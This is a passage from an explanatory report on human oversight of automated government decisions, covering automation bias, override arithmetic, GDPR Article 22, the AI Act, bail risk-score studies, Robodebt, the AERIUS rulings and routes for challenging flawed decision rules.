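Finally, overriding the program must not be riskier for the official than following it. A manager may count every override against the official in an appraisal. Even if managers don't do this, an official who wrongly overrides the program has nobody else to blame, while one who wrongly follows it can blame the program.

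Psychologists use the term automation bias for relying too heavily on automated advice and neglecting other information. An official may also follow a program out of caution, which can look the same from outside but needs a different remedy. Training on the program's weaknesses may help an official who trusts it too much, but it will not help one who knows the program is wrong and follows it for fear of a bad appraisal.

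### How many errors overrides remove

Officials can also override recommendations that were right. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 50 are wrong. Overriding a wrong recommendation removes an error, and overriding a right one adds an error. The table compares three invented offices.

| Office | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors left |
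|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 2% | 40 | 19 | 29 |
| B | 60% | 4% | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| C | 4% | 0% | 2 | 0 | 48 |

Office B catches most of the system's mistakes and still ends up with more errors than the system would have made alone, because there are 19 right recommendations for every wrong one. In general, if *w* of *N* recommendations are wrong, and officials override a share *h* of the wrong ones and a share *f* of the right ones, then

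errors left = *w*(1 − *h*) + (*N* − *w*)*f*

This is less than *w* only if *h*/*f* > (*N* − *w*)/*w*. In the example, officials must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. The total number of overrides is little evidence of whether they are, since office A overrides 59 recommendations and office B overrides 68.

The condition is much easier to meet where the system is often wrong. In the earlier example, the municipality's program was wrong about 180 of the 300 long stays. Officials who continued all 300 payments without reading any files would remove 180 errors and add 120. Even careless overrides would therefore reduce the total number of errors until the municipality changed the rule, which it should do when the program is wrong this often.

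These sums give all errors equal weight. An agency that thinks wrongly stopping a benefit is worse than wrongly paying one should give wrongful stops more weight, which makes overrides in the claimant's favour more worthwhile.

### When the law treats a decision as automated

Whether a human took part in a decision matters in European Union law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Under *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice judgment usually known as SCHUFA, Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

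When all three hold, the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies, even if nobody complains. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

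Public authorities mostly rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. The Dutch act that implements the GDPR allows automated decisions without profiling where they are necessary for a legal duty or a task in the public interest. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their behaviour. A program that only counts days abroad would probably fall under the Dutch exception, so Article 22 does not guarantee that an official will look at the file before the payments stop.

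In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her, it told her her score and outlined the method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its customers decided whether to lend.

The CJEU disagreed. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low. The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the third party, here the bank, "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not find out what had happened, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank would be unable to explain it.

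The same rule could apply to a municipality that buys fraud scores from a supplier and suspends nearly everyone with a high score. Having an official sign the suspensions would not solve the problem. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". Neither they nor the court set a minimum percentage of overrides, and a percentage would be a poor test because officials may follow an accurate score 98% of the time after reading every file, or follow an inaccurate one just as often without reading any.

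Supervisors do enforce Article 22. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber in August 2026 for deactivating drivers' accounts without adequate human review. Uber's system could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The investigation covered 2018 to 2022 and followed complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber said it would appeal.

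Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed loosening it, but the member states dropped the idea in an early compromise text, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks with the European Parliament were still to come. The United Kingdom has already moved away from the EU rule. Rijo explains that since 5 February 2026, British law has permitted significant automated decisions with safeguards, except where they use sensitive data such as health records.

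### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made without a human, while Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

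High-risk systems include many that authorities use to decide on public benefits or asylum applications, or that help judges research and apply the law. The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, described by the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for stand-alone systems of this type as 2 December 2027. AI built into products already covered by EU safety law has until 2 August 2028.

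The two articles explicitly mention the competence and authority an official needs, but they set no minimum time per file and do not protect an official whose manager dislikes overrides. Officials also won't learn about the sick mother from training on automation bias.

The AI Act also leaves out many older systems. Its recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people, so the municipality's 28-day program would probably fall outside Article 14, although a model trained on that program's past decisions could fall within it.

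### Judges and risk scores

Researchers have studied overrides most closely in American criminal courts. In Dane County, Wisconsin, they ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment. The judge had to choose between releasing a defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and imposing cash bail. The system calculated a recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it only in a random selection. The figures below come from the trial's interim data in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

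| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched it | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| System favoured cash bail, judge chose signature bond | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| System favoured signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

Showing the judge the system's recommendation raised agreement between the two by only 5.6 percentage points. They agreed in about three-quarters of cases when the judge saw the recommendation, and in 70% when the judge did not. An agency that records only how often its staff follow the system cannot tell whether the system influenced them or they would have made the same decisions without it.

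Seeing the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, measured by whether defendants missed court dates or committed new offences. Following the system in every case would have been worse, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have attended court and committed no new offences. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found tentative signs that the scores made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom the system rated as risky.

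*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that overrides turned out worse in a large mid-Atlantic city. Judges there overrode 12% of recommendations to release a defendant and more than half of recommendations to detain one. The researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to compare each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points.

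The other 10% of the judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants who looked similar in the data, but they made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and the less successful judges to factors such as race. The less successful judges also detained more low-risk people after a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Extra information therefore helps only if the user can tell what is relevant. Most judges in the city also had little chance to learn more, since they usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes.

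### Overrides with a different purpose

Bail judges in that city may consider only whether the defendant is likely to miss court or offend again, so the researchers could check the decisions against what happened. Many legal decisions have several aims, so an override that makes predictions worse can still be legally correct.

Virginia's courts introduced a risk score in the early 2000s to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares offenders just below and just above the cutoff for recommending that a judge keep them out of prison. Those just below it, who received the recommendation, were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations. Overall imprisonment did not fall, reoffending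 showed no robust decline, and judges seemed to use the score less over time.

Age was part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so their youth raised their risk scores, while judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. Use of the score increased young defendants' chance of going to prison, relative to older defendants, by 4 percentage points. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. These overrides count as errors if reoffending is the only measure, but someone who thinks young offenders are less to blame would see them as corrections, because the score left out blame.

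Discretion helps an individual claimant only if the official exercises it for a legally acceptable reason, but officials can also override a system for reasons the law forbids. In the Virginia courts where the score had most influence, racial disparities increased, partly because judges were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. The Intercept (2020) reported that judges in Kentucky overrode moderate scores to impose cash bail more often when the defendant was Black.

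### Who takes the blame

Kentucky also provides evidence about the risk of departing from a recommendation. Judges there already had access to defendants' risk levels when a policy introduced in June 2011 began advising them not to set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the effect of this advice from that of the risk information and finds that the advice increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases close to the line between moderate and high risk.

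Lenient bail also became more common for people facing minor charges who had no risk factors. The judges almost certainly didn't need a score to recognise that these defendants were low-risk. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows the recommendation can share the blame if the defendant commits a crime. The results are consistent with this, but the study observed judges' decisions, not their motives.

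Recommendations had much less influence than their designers might have hoped. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that full compliance with them in Kentucky would have raised the share of defendants released by 37 percentage points, but the share rose by only four points, from 63% to 67%. The two figures measure different things, since a defendant who could afford money bail might have been released under the old policy too.

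Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this literature in *Man and Machine* and conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most and that judges do not appear to rely on them too much. This is good evidence against assuming that everyone has automation bias. But it comes overwhelmingly from the United States, and from judges, who have far more authority and independence than a benefits clerk.

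### Officials with less independence

Staff in Polish job centres, by contrast, could change a computer program's decisions but rarely did. From 2014, the program sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. According to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), staff changed the category in fewer than one case in a hundred. Their reasons included lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. The figure doesn't show how many categories were wrong, but the reasons suggest that staff left some mistakes uncorrected.

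Immigration officials in the United States also responded strongly to recommendations. Albright cites Hausman (2024), who found that the share of detainees released by Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency's software stopped recommending release. The risk predictions changed at the same time, so the missing recommendation may not explain the whole drop.

Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They use a risk score when deciding whether to investigate a report that a child is in danger. A technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family, including what the caller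 had told them.

Direct evidence on officials who use language models is scarce. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a language model as a replacement for the Dane County judge, and it made worse bail decisions than the judge did, though newer models may do better. The closest recent experiment on overrides comes from medicine. Qazi and colleagues (2025) trained doctors in Pakistan to use AI, then gave them diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. Doctors who received some deliberately wrong advice scored about 73% on the diagnostic tasks, compared with about 85% for those who received only correct advice. A language model's draft decision could mislead an official in the same way, because it gives reasons as well as an answer, and the official may not think to look for missing reasons.

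### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, an American researcher on algorithms in government, has made the best-known case against relying on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to monitor and correct algorithms as the policies expect. The policies then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can point to the official at the end of the process without having to fix the software or justify its use. When something goes wrong, the official takes the blame for the designers' mistake.

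European law gives agencies some reason to behave like this. Adding a human reviewer can take a decision outside Article 22, and a reviewer costs least when they spend only a few seconds on each file. The SCHUFA judgment and the ban on token reviews reduce this incentive, but only if a supervisor or court finds out how the reviewers work. Many Dutch authorities say that a civil servant always checks the outcome, but this assurance is worth little unless we know what the civil servant can see and change.

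Defenders of human oversight can point to Allegheny County, where staff noticed wrong scores, and to the 10% of bail judges who improved on the algorithm. They can also reply that removing the human would leave the same flawed system with nobody to correct it. A claimant may also reasonably want somebody to answer for the decision, whether or not that person reduces the error rate.

These replies justify keeping the official, but not approving a bad system because an official oversees it. Green proposes that an agency should first have to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and give evidence that its form of oversight works, then submit both to public scrutiny. The municipality could test its oversight by secretly including known mistakes in a batch of test files and counting how many its officials caught. It should also include correct recommendations, or it would mistake office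 B in the earlier table for a success.

### Designs that keep judgement alive

Many systems require users to give reasons for an override. This produces useful records, but a busy official will tend to agree with the recommendation if disagreeing means writing a paragraph instead of clicking once. A fairer design would require reasons for any decision that harms the claimant, whether or not it follows the recommendation. The official should have to cite a fact about the case, because a reason such as "longer than 28 days" only repeats what the program has already calculated.

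A free-text box would let the claimant state facts that the form does not cover. Any answer would pause the automatic stop and send the file to an official. Some people will not know what is relevant or will write badly, so the official would sometimes need to call them. The box is useless if the official cannot act on what the claimant writes.

*A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether police bodies may share data under European rules. If no rule leads to a conclusion, the system works out which additional facts would most likely settle the matter and asks the user for them. If the rules contradict each other, it records the conflict for an expert, who can correct the rules.

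This design catches gaps and contradictions, but a rule that is simply wrong causes neither. The municipality's program would conclude that a six-week stay is too long without flagging a problem. It would prompt the user for information about the sick mother only if somebody had already written a rule that made the reason for the stay relevant.

Another option is to hide the recommendation until the official has made a provisional decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that designs that make people think before accepting advice reduced overreliance, though participants liked those designs less. But people may then ignore good advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Deciding first also uses up much of the time the software was meant to save.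 An agency could do this for a random sample of files to measure, as in Dane County, how much the recommendations change decisions.

None of these designs changes the system for the next claimant. If officials override the 28-day limit one file at a time, each carer still depends on getting an official who knows about the mother and has time to act. The agency should record the reason for each override and send the records to someone who can change the decision rule. Twenty overrides for carers would be a strong sign that the rule is too narrow. The records would also let the agency check whether officials override more often for some groups than for others when there is no legal reason for the difference.

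Officials will record their reasons honestly only if managers don't use the records against them. Otherwise a sympathetic official may go back to splitting long stays into short ones. If the municipality corrected the rule after the first twenty overrides, the other 160 claimants whose long stays were justified would no longer need a sympathetic official.

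## Can courts, supervisors and the public see and correct the rules inside a system?

A claimant whose payments stop on day 29 may never reach an official who knows about the sick mother. In its letter, the municipality gives the dates of the stay and concludes that it was not temporary. To challenge the decision properly, the claimant has to discover that the 28-day limit comes from the program, not the statute. A court or supervisor then has to correct the limit, preferably for everyone it affects.

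### What outsiders can find out

Governments let outsiders examine their systems in several ways, and each way exposes different mistakes. The table shows what each would probably reveal about the invented municipality's program.

| What the outsider gets | The 28-day limit | No field for the reason | A blank return date stops payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description in a public register | Probably not | No | No |
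| Decision rules and a list of the data | Yes | Yes | Only if the rules include default values |
| Source code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of one decision | Yes | Only if the claimant asks about the reason | Only if this claimant left the date blank |

Source code reveals the most, but few claimants can read it, and the programmer's unusable exception for carers could mislead even a lawyer who can read it. Published decision rules are easier to compare with the statute, but they only describe the code, so somebody has to check that the code applies them.

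France has unusually broad publication duties. Under the 2016 Digital Republic Act, an authority that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must say so in the decision. If the person affected asks, the authority must explain how far the algorithm contributed, which data it used, and which parameters and weights it applied to their situation. Authorities with at least 50 staff, except small municipalities, must also publish the rules of the main algorithms behind their individual decisions. Anyone can request source code as an administrative document, but an authority can withhold it for reasons such as security.

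Some outsiders use published code. In March 2016, after a researcher's request, an administrative court in Paris ordered the tax authority to release the source code of its income tax calculator. Three computer scientists, Denis Merigoux, Raphaël Monat and Jonathan Protzenko, later rebuilt the calculator from the released files. They found that the authority had withheld part of the program for security reasons, so the public code alone could not reproduce every tax bill. They needed the authority's help to complete the work and test the result.

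The French family benefits fund scores recipients to decide whose files to check. In 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of two older versions of the scoring system and found that a low income, unemployment and an address in a poor neighbourhood all raised the score. The fund had refused to release the version it was using at the time. In October 2024 a coalition of fifteen organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring.

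In both examples, publication helped because a few people with technical skills had the time to study a system that affected millions. Neither example involved ordinary taxpayers or benefit recipients reading the code themselves. A small municipality's program might attract no such attention, even if the municipality published all its code.

Publishing a decision rule also does not explain why an agency thinks the rule is lawful. In 2019, the Norwegian committee that drafted a new Public Administration Act proposed that agencies should document the legal content of their automated systems. Such a record would resemble the Dutch specification file. An outsider could then read the lawyer's email about four weeks alongside the resulting limit and notice that the email did not justify the limit.

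A system that learns from data may have no rule to publish. The French Constitutional Council ruled in 2018 that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control. The authority must be able to explain to the person, in detail and in an understandable form, how the algorithm handled their case.

### Registers

The Dutch government runs a public register in which authorities describe their algorithms. One entry, *Case Matcher*, describes a search tool used by the IND, the Dutch immigration service. Staff can use it to find applications similar to the one they are assessing, so that they treat asylum seekers equally. The IND began using the tool in July 2021. When it last changed the entry, in May 2024, it had left the impact assessment field blank.

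An asylum lawyer who reads the entry learns that the tool exists and can ask whether an officer used it in a client's case. To find out whether it led to equal treatment, the lawyer would need to know the tool's criteria for similar cases and which earlier cases it showed the officer.

Researchers study these systems. Lokin cites the register's description of how The Hague processes applications for social assistance, and *Algorithmic Governance*, Warmerdam's 2025 master's thesis, is about CaseMatcher. Evidence that claimants consult the register is much harder to find. Most would have no reason to look for an algorithm unless their letter mentioned one.

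The EU AI Act adds a European database in which public authorities must register their use of high-risk AI systems. Registrations for law enforcement, migration and asylum go into a section that the public cannot see. So even if CaseMatcher counted as high-risk, asylum seekers would still depend on the Dutch register to learn about it.

### The right to an explanation

A person who has received an automated decision covered by Article 22 of the GDPR is entitled under Article 15 to ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. The EU Court of Justice explained what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

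The court held that the customer was entitled to learn which procedure and principles the credit agency had applied to her data. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If an agency objects that this would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in each case.

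An explanation like this could help the claimant with the sick mother. If the municipality wrote that payment would have continued had the claimant returned nine days earlier, the limit would be obvious. The claimant could also ask whether an illness in the family would have made a difference. A truthful answer would reveal that the program cannot take illness into account, which a lawyer needs to know. The claimant would still have to compare the limit with the statute, since an accurate explanation of a program does not show that its rules are lawful.

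Some authorities explain too little even when people ask. Applicants for a gun licence in the Netherlands must take a computerised test called the e-screener. Several people asked the chief of police for their personal data, and the chief gave them only their test results. According to a case summary by Rechtspraak (2026), the website of the Dutch judiciary, the Council of State ruled in May 2026 that the chief also had to state how far the test involved profiling and automated decision-making. The court rejected the idea that only the minister was responsible, so the applicants could exercise their rights against either the minister or the chief.

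Article 86 of the AI Act creates another right to an explanation. A person can ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 can apply when an official makes the final decision. The municipality's original program probably falls outside the Act, so this right would not cover it.

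The Act may also not cover an official who pastes a claimant's file into a general chatbot. Its list of high-risk systems covers those "intended" for purposes such as assessing benefits. Lokin points out that this could refer to the developer's intention or the user's. She cites another Dutch author, De Weerd, who thinks only the developer's intention counts. On that reading, a chatbot that its supplier built for no particular purpose would fall outside the list, even if it had shaped the official's decision.

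### The AERIUS judgments

An explanation is of limited use if nobody independent can judge whether the rule is right. *Conclusions*, the final chapter of a COHUBICOL study on text-driven law, argues that a norm people cannot contest in court is discipline, management or administration rather than a legal norm. People also need an independent court to settle what the disputed rule means, which a court would not do if it only checked whether the program counted 28 days correctly.

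Dutch judges faced this problem in cases about nitrogen, which damages heathland and other protected nature. AERIUS Calculator estimates how much nitrogen from a farm or road will settle on each spot in a nature area. For a farm, the user enters details such as the number of cows and the type of barn, and the software calculates how far the ammonia spreads. From 2015, a national programme gave these estimates legal consequences. Farmers whose extra nitrogen stayed below a threshold needed no permit. Above that threshold, the authorities used the calculation to decide whether the nature area had room for more nitrogen.

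Opponents of permits for livestock farms went to court to dispute the results of a calculator the government had commissioned, but they could not properly check how it had reached those results. The government could ask the calculator's developers about any figure.

The case reached the division of the Council of State that acts as the highest court in such matters. In its judgment of 17 May 2017, the court accepted that automating part of a decision can have advantages. But a party facing a "black box" cannot check what the decision is based on, which makes the parties unequal in court.

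The court therefore ordered the responsible members of the government to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the calculator. They had to do so fully, in good time, on their own initiative and in a form accessible to others. Opponents could then assess the calculator or hire an expert to do so, and give reasons for disputing it. The judges also needed this information to review whether a permit was lawful.

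For the invented municipality, the 28-day limit is a choice, the departure and return dates are data, and treating a claimant with no return date as still abroad is an assumption. Publishing all three would give a claimant's lawyer most of what they need for a good appeal. The duty to publish goes further than a right to request documents, because people cannot ask about a choice they do not know exists.

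In July 2018 the Council of State applied the same reasoning to a decision on the route of a new road. According to Lokin, it found in these cases that people had too little insight into AERIUS's algorithms and data to be on an equal footing with the authorities. That August, the Dutch Supreme Court took a similar approach to homeowners disputing computer-generated tax valuations of their homes.

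Even when authorities disclose how a system works, people may need an expert to understand it. An environmental organisation may be able to pay for one, or find a member who understands atmospheric models, but a benefit claimant usually can't. A policy can also be unlawful even if its calculations are transparent and accurate. In May 2019 the Council of State ruled that authorities could no longer base permits on the nitrogen programme, because it allowed extra nitrogen in advance by relying on conservation measures whose benefits were uncertain.

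### CaseMatcher in court

The AERIUS approach is harder to apply to a search tool like CaseMatcher, which does not calculate whether somebody qualifies for asylum. But the retrieval experiment with Chinese law students showed that the selection of earlier cases can influence a decision, so an asylum seeker has good reason to ask which cases the officer saw.

Two rulings by the Hague district court in 2026 dealt with CaseMatcher. Lokin cites them as evidence that administrative judges now set strict requirements for the reasons authorities give when they use such systems. The parties disagreed about whether CaseMatcher is an AI application.

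That disagreement matters for rights under the AI Act, such as the one in Article 86. It matters less for the duty to give reasons, because Dutch administrative law requires every decision to rest on proper reasons, whatever tools the official used. A court can therefore ask how the earlier cases influenced a refusal without first deciding what counts as AI.

A useful explanation would give the characteristics that made the cases similar and what the officer concluded from them. For instance, an officer might doubt an applicant's account because it differs from the accounts of other applicants from the same town. The applicant could then reply that they lived in another district or fled a year later. If the officer wrote only that the account was implausible, the applicant would not know about the comparison and could not dispute it.

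The files of other asylum seekers are confidential, which limits what the IND can disclose. Dutch courts can examine a confidential document that one of the parties is not allowed to see, but they need that party's permission to base a judgment on it. The IND could also describe the relevant features of the earlier cases without revealing who the people were. Neither solution lets the applicant look for a similar case that the search missed.

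### How Robodebt survived its appeals

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long a system can keep applying an unlawful rule despite successful appeals. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Robodebt compared the earnings people had reported with annual figures from the tax office. If the two differed and the person did not provide enough evidence to explain why, the system divided the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.

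In an invented example, a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. She claims benefit only in the 13 fortnights without work. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

| | Her actual income while on benefit | Income after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit per fortnight | A$500 | A$300 |
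| Supposed overpayment in 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$2,600 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the system raises a debt of A$2,600. Averaging is harmless for someone who earns the same amount all year, but it is wrong for many people who need benefits for only part of a year, and those were the people the system was checking.

The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme in 2022 and 2023 found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging income in this way was not consistent with the legislation. The government started the scheme anyway in 2015 and greatly expanded it the following year.

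In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income alone did not prove a debt. He gave several similar decisions that year. His division of the tribunal did not publish its decisions, so a recipient with an identical debt could not find his reasoning. The government could have appealed to a higher division, which did publish its decisions, but chose not to appeal, and the system continued to use averaging.

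The Commonwealth Ombudsman looked at the whole scheme in the same period. Its April 2017 report criticised the letters and the online service, but concluded that the debts were accurate given the information the department had when it made its decisions. The report did not settle whether averaging was lawful. The Royal Commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman about the legal advice.

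A court came close to deciding the question in 2019, after Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued. The government recalculated her debt as zero, which removed most of the dispute. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, also sued. In November 2019, shortly before a hearing, the government conceded that it had no lawful basis for her debt. It had just announced that it would stop relying on averages alone.

The scheme had lasted more than four years, including 32 months after Carney's first ruling. By then the government had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people on the basis of averaging. It had to repay the money, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

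Carney identified the legal error quickly, even though the program was not public. The tribunal's rulings did not get the error fixed because the government treated each one as the end of one person's case. The Royal Commission recommended publishing the tribunal's important first-instance decisions on social security. Publication would help the next claimant's lawyer, but it would not force an agency to change its software.

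### Why a successful appeal repairs so little

The invented municipality illustrates the difference between winning a case and changing a rule. Its 28-day limit wrongly ends the benefit of 180 people a year whose long stays are temporary. Suppose that every year is the same, 5% of these people appeal, and two thirds of those appeals succeed. That gives nine appeals and six successes a year. The table compares three ways the municipality could respond over five years.

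| The municipality's response | People who wrongly lose the benefit | People who get it back | People left without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays only the people who win | 900 | 30 | 870 |
| It changes the rule after two years | 360 | 12 | 348 |
| It changes the rule after two years and reopens all earlier cases | 360 | 360 | 0 |

Changing the rule after two years spares 540 people in the remaining three years, but does not help the 348 who have already lost and did not win an appeal. In Dutch law, a decision normally becomes final if nobody objects within six weeks, even if it turns out to be unlawful. The agency may have the power to reopen a decision, but most of these people can't require it to do so.

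Reopening the cases is also hard if the system has not kept the right information. The municipality has no record of why people went abroad, so it cannot pick out the 360. It would have to write to all 600 people with long stays in those two years and ask for their reasons. Some will have moved, or will no longer have a doctor's letter to prove that a relative was ill.

Appeals are much better at exposing a rule than at repairing its effects. If each of the *n* people who wrongly lose the benefit independently has a probability *q* of obtaining a court judgment, the chance of at least one judgment is

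1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With 180 people and a probability of 2% each, the chance of at least one judgment is about 97%, so a court would almost certainly see the limit in the first year. If the municipality pays three out of four of the claimants who would otherwise get a judgment, the probability falls to 0.5% and the chance of a judgment to about 59%. An agency that settles every case can avoid a judgment altogether. Each settlement benefits the claimant but deprives everybody else of a possible precedent.

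People may not get full redress even when an authority admits a mistake. Lokin describes a tenant who loses his rent allowance because the population register wrongly lists someone else at his address. He does not know about the registration because main occupants get no notice when another person registers at their address. The benefits agency cannot change the register, so he has to convince his municipality that the other person does not live there, which is difficult to prove. Even if he succeeds, the correction is not retroactive, so he does not get the lost allowance.

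Agencies often insist on the register's data, although the legislation leaves some room to depart from them. Lokin argues that an effective remedy would correct the wrong information everywhere an authority has used it, as well as its consequences. This does not fit the present division of responsibilities, in which each authority answers only for its own decisions.

### Challenging the rule itself

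Some court cases address the rule itself. In Britain, four working mothers challenged the way Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, counted their wages. The system calculated the benefit over fixed monthly periods. If a payday fell at a weekend and the employer paid a day or two early, two monthly salaries could be counted in one period and none in the next. The system then treated the mothers' income as twice its real level in the first month, and some lost hundreds of pounds a year.

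The government argued, among other things, that an exception would be costly and would disrupt an automated system. In *Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal found it irrational to leave the problem unsolved. The government amended the regulations that November, so the change applied to everyone paid monthly in the same way as the four women. The ruling could have this wider effect because the women had challenged the regulations and the refusal to change them, rather than only asking for their own payments to be corrected.

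Organisations can sometimes sue on behalf of people who do not know that a system has affected them. A Dutch coalition of civil society groups did so over SyRI, a system that combined data from different authorities to identify possible welfare fraud. The state did not disclose the risk model or the indicators. In February 2020 the Hague district court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, in part because outsiders could not verify how the system worked. The government stopped using it.

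Both cases took organisation, lawyers and years of work, and both depended on somebody recognising a pattern. The four mothers had bank statements showing two salaries in a month, and the coalition could read SyRI's legal basis. The 28-day limit is not in any regulation, so a group challenging it would first have to collect letters from several carers and notice that the payments all stopped on the same day.

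### Supervisors that can examine a whole system

A supervisor can start by examining the program and then look for the people its rules harm, without waiting for one of them to appeal. However, supervisors have different powers, and those with the best access to a system cannot always correct it.

| Supervisor | What it can demand | Access to code | Power to order a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit court | Information from the bodies it audits | Yes, if it needs the code for an audit | No, it makes recommendations |
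| Ombudsman | Documents and answers from authorities | Possible, but complaints and documents are the usual starting point | Usually no |
| Data protection authority | All information it needs to enforce the GDPR | Yes, if the code processes personal data | Yes, and it can impose fines |
| Market surveillance authority under the AI Act | Documentation and data sets for high-risk AI systems | Yes, after a reasoned request, if other checks are not enough | Yes, it can restrict or withdraw a system |

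Audit courts have the broadest view of government systems. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that only three met all its basic requirements. The police, for example, had not checked their crime prediction system for bias. The requirements included management, privacy and IT security as well as the model and its data. An algorithm can meet most of them and still apply a statute incorrectly, so auditing its legal content requires lawyers to compare the decision rules with the statute.

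The Court of Audit reports to parliament, which can press a minister to act. But it investigated the errors at UWV only after they had become public. It audits central government, so a local audit office would audit the invented municipality. That office may have only a handful of staff to cover everything from roads to youth care.

Ombudsmen often hear about a problem early because people can complain free of charge. They can also investigate more widely than a judge deciding a single case. But they depend heavily on honest answers from the agency, as Robodebt showed. An ombudsman who receives an incomplete file may reassure the public about an unlawful system, which is worse than not investigating.

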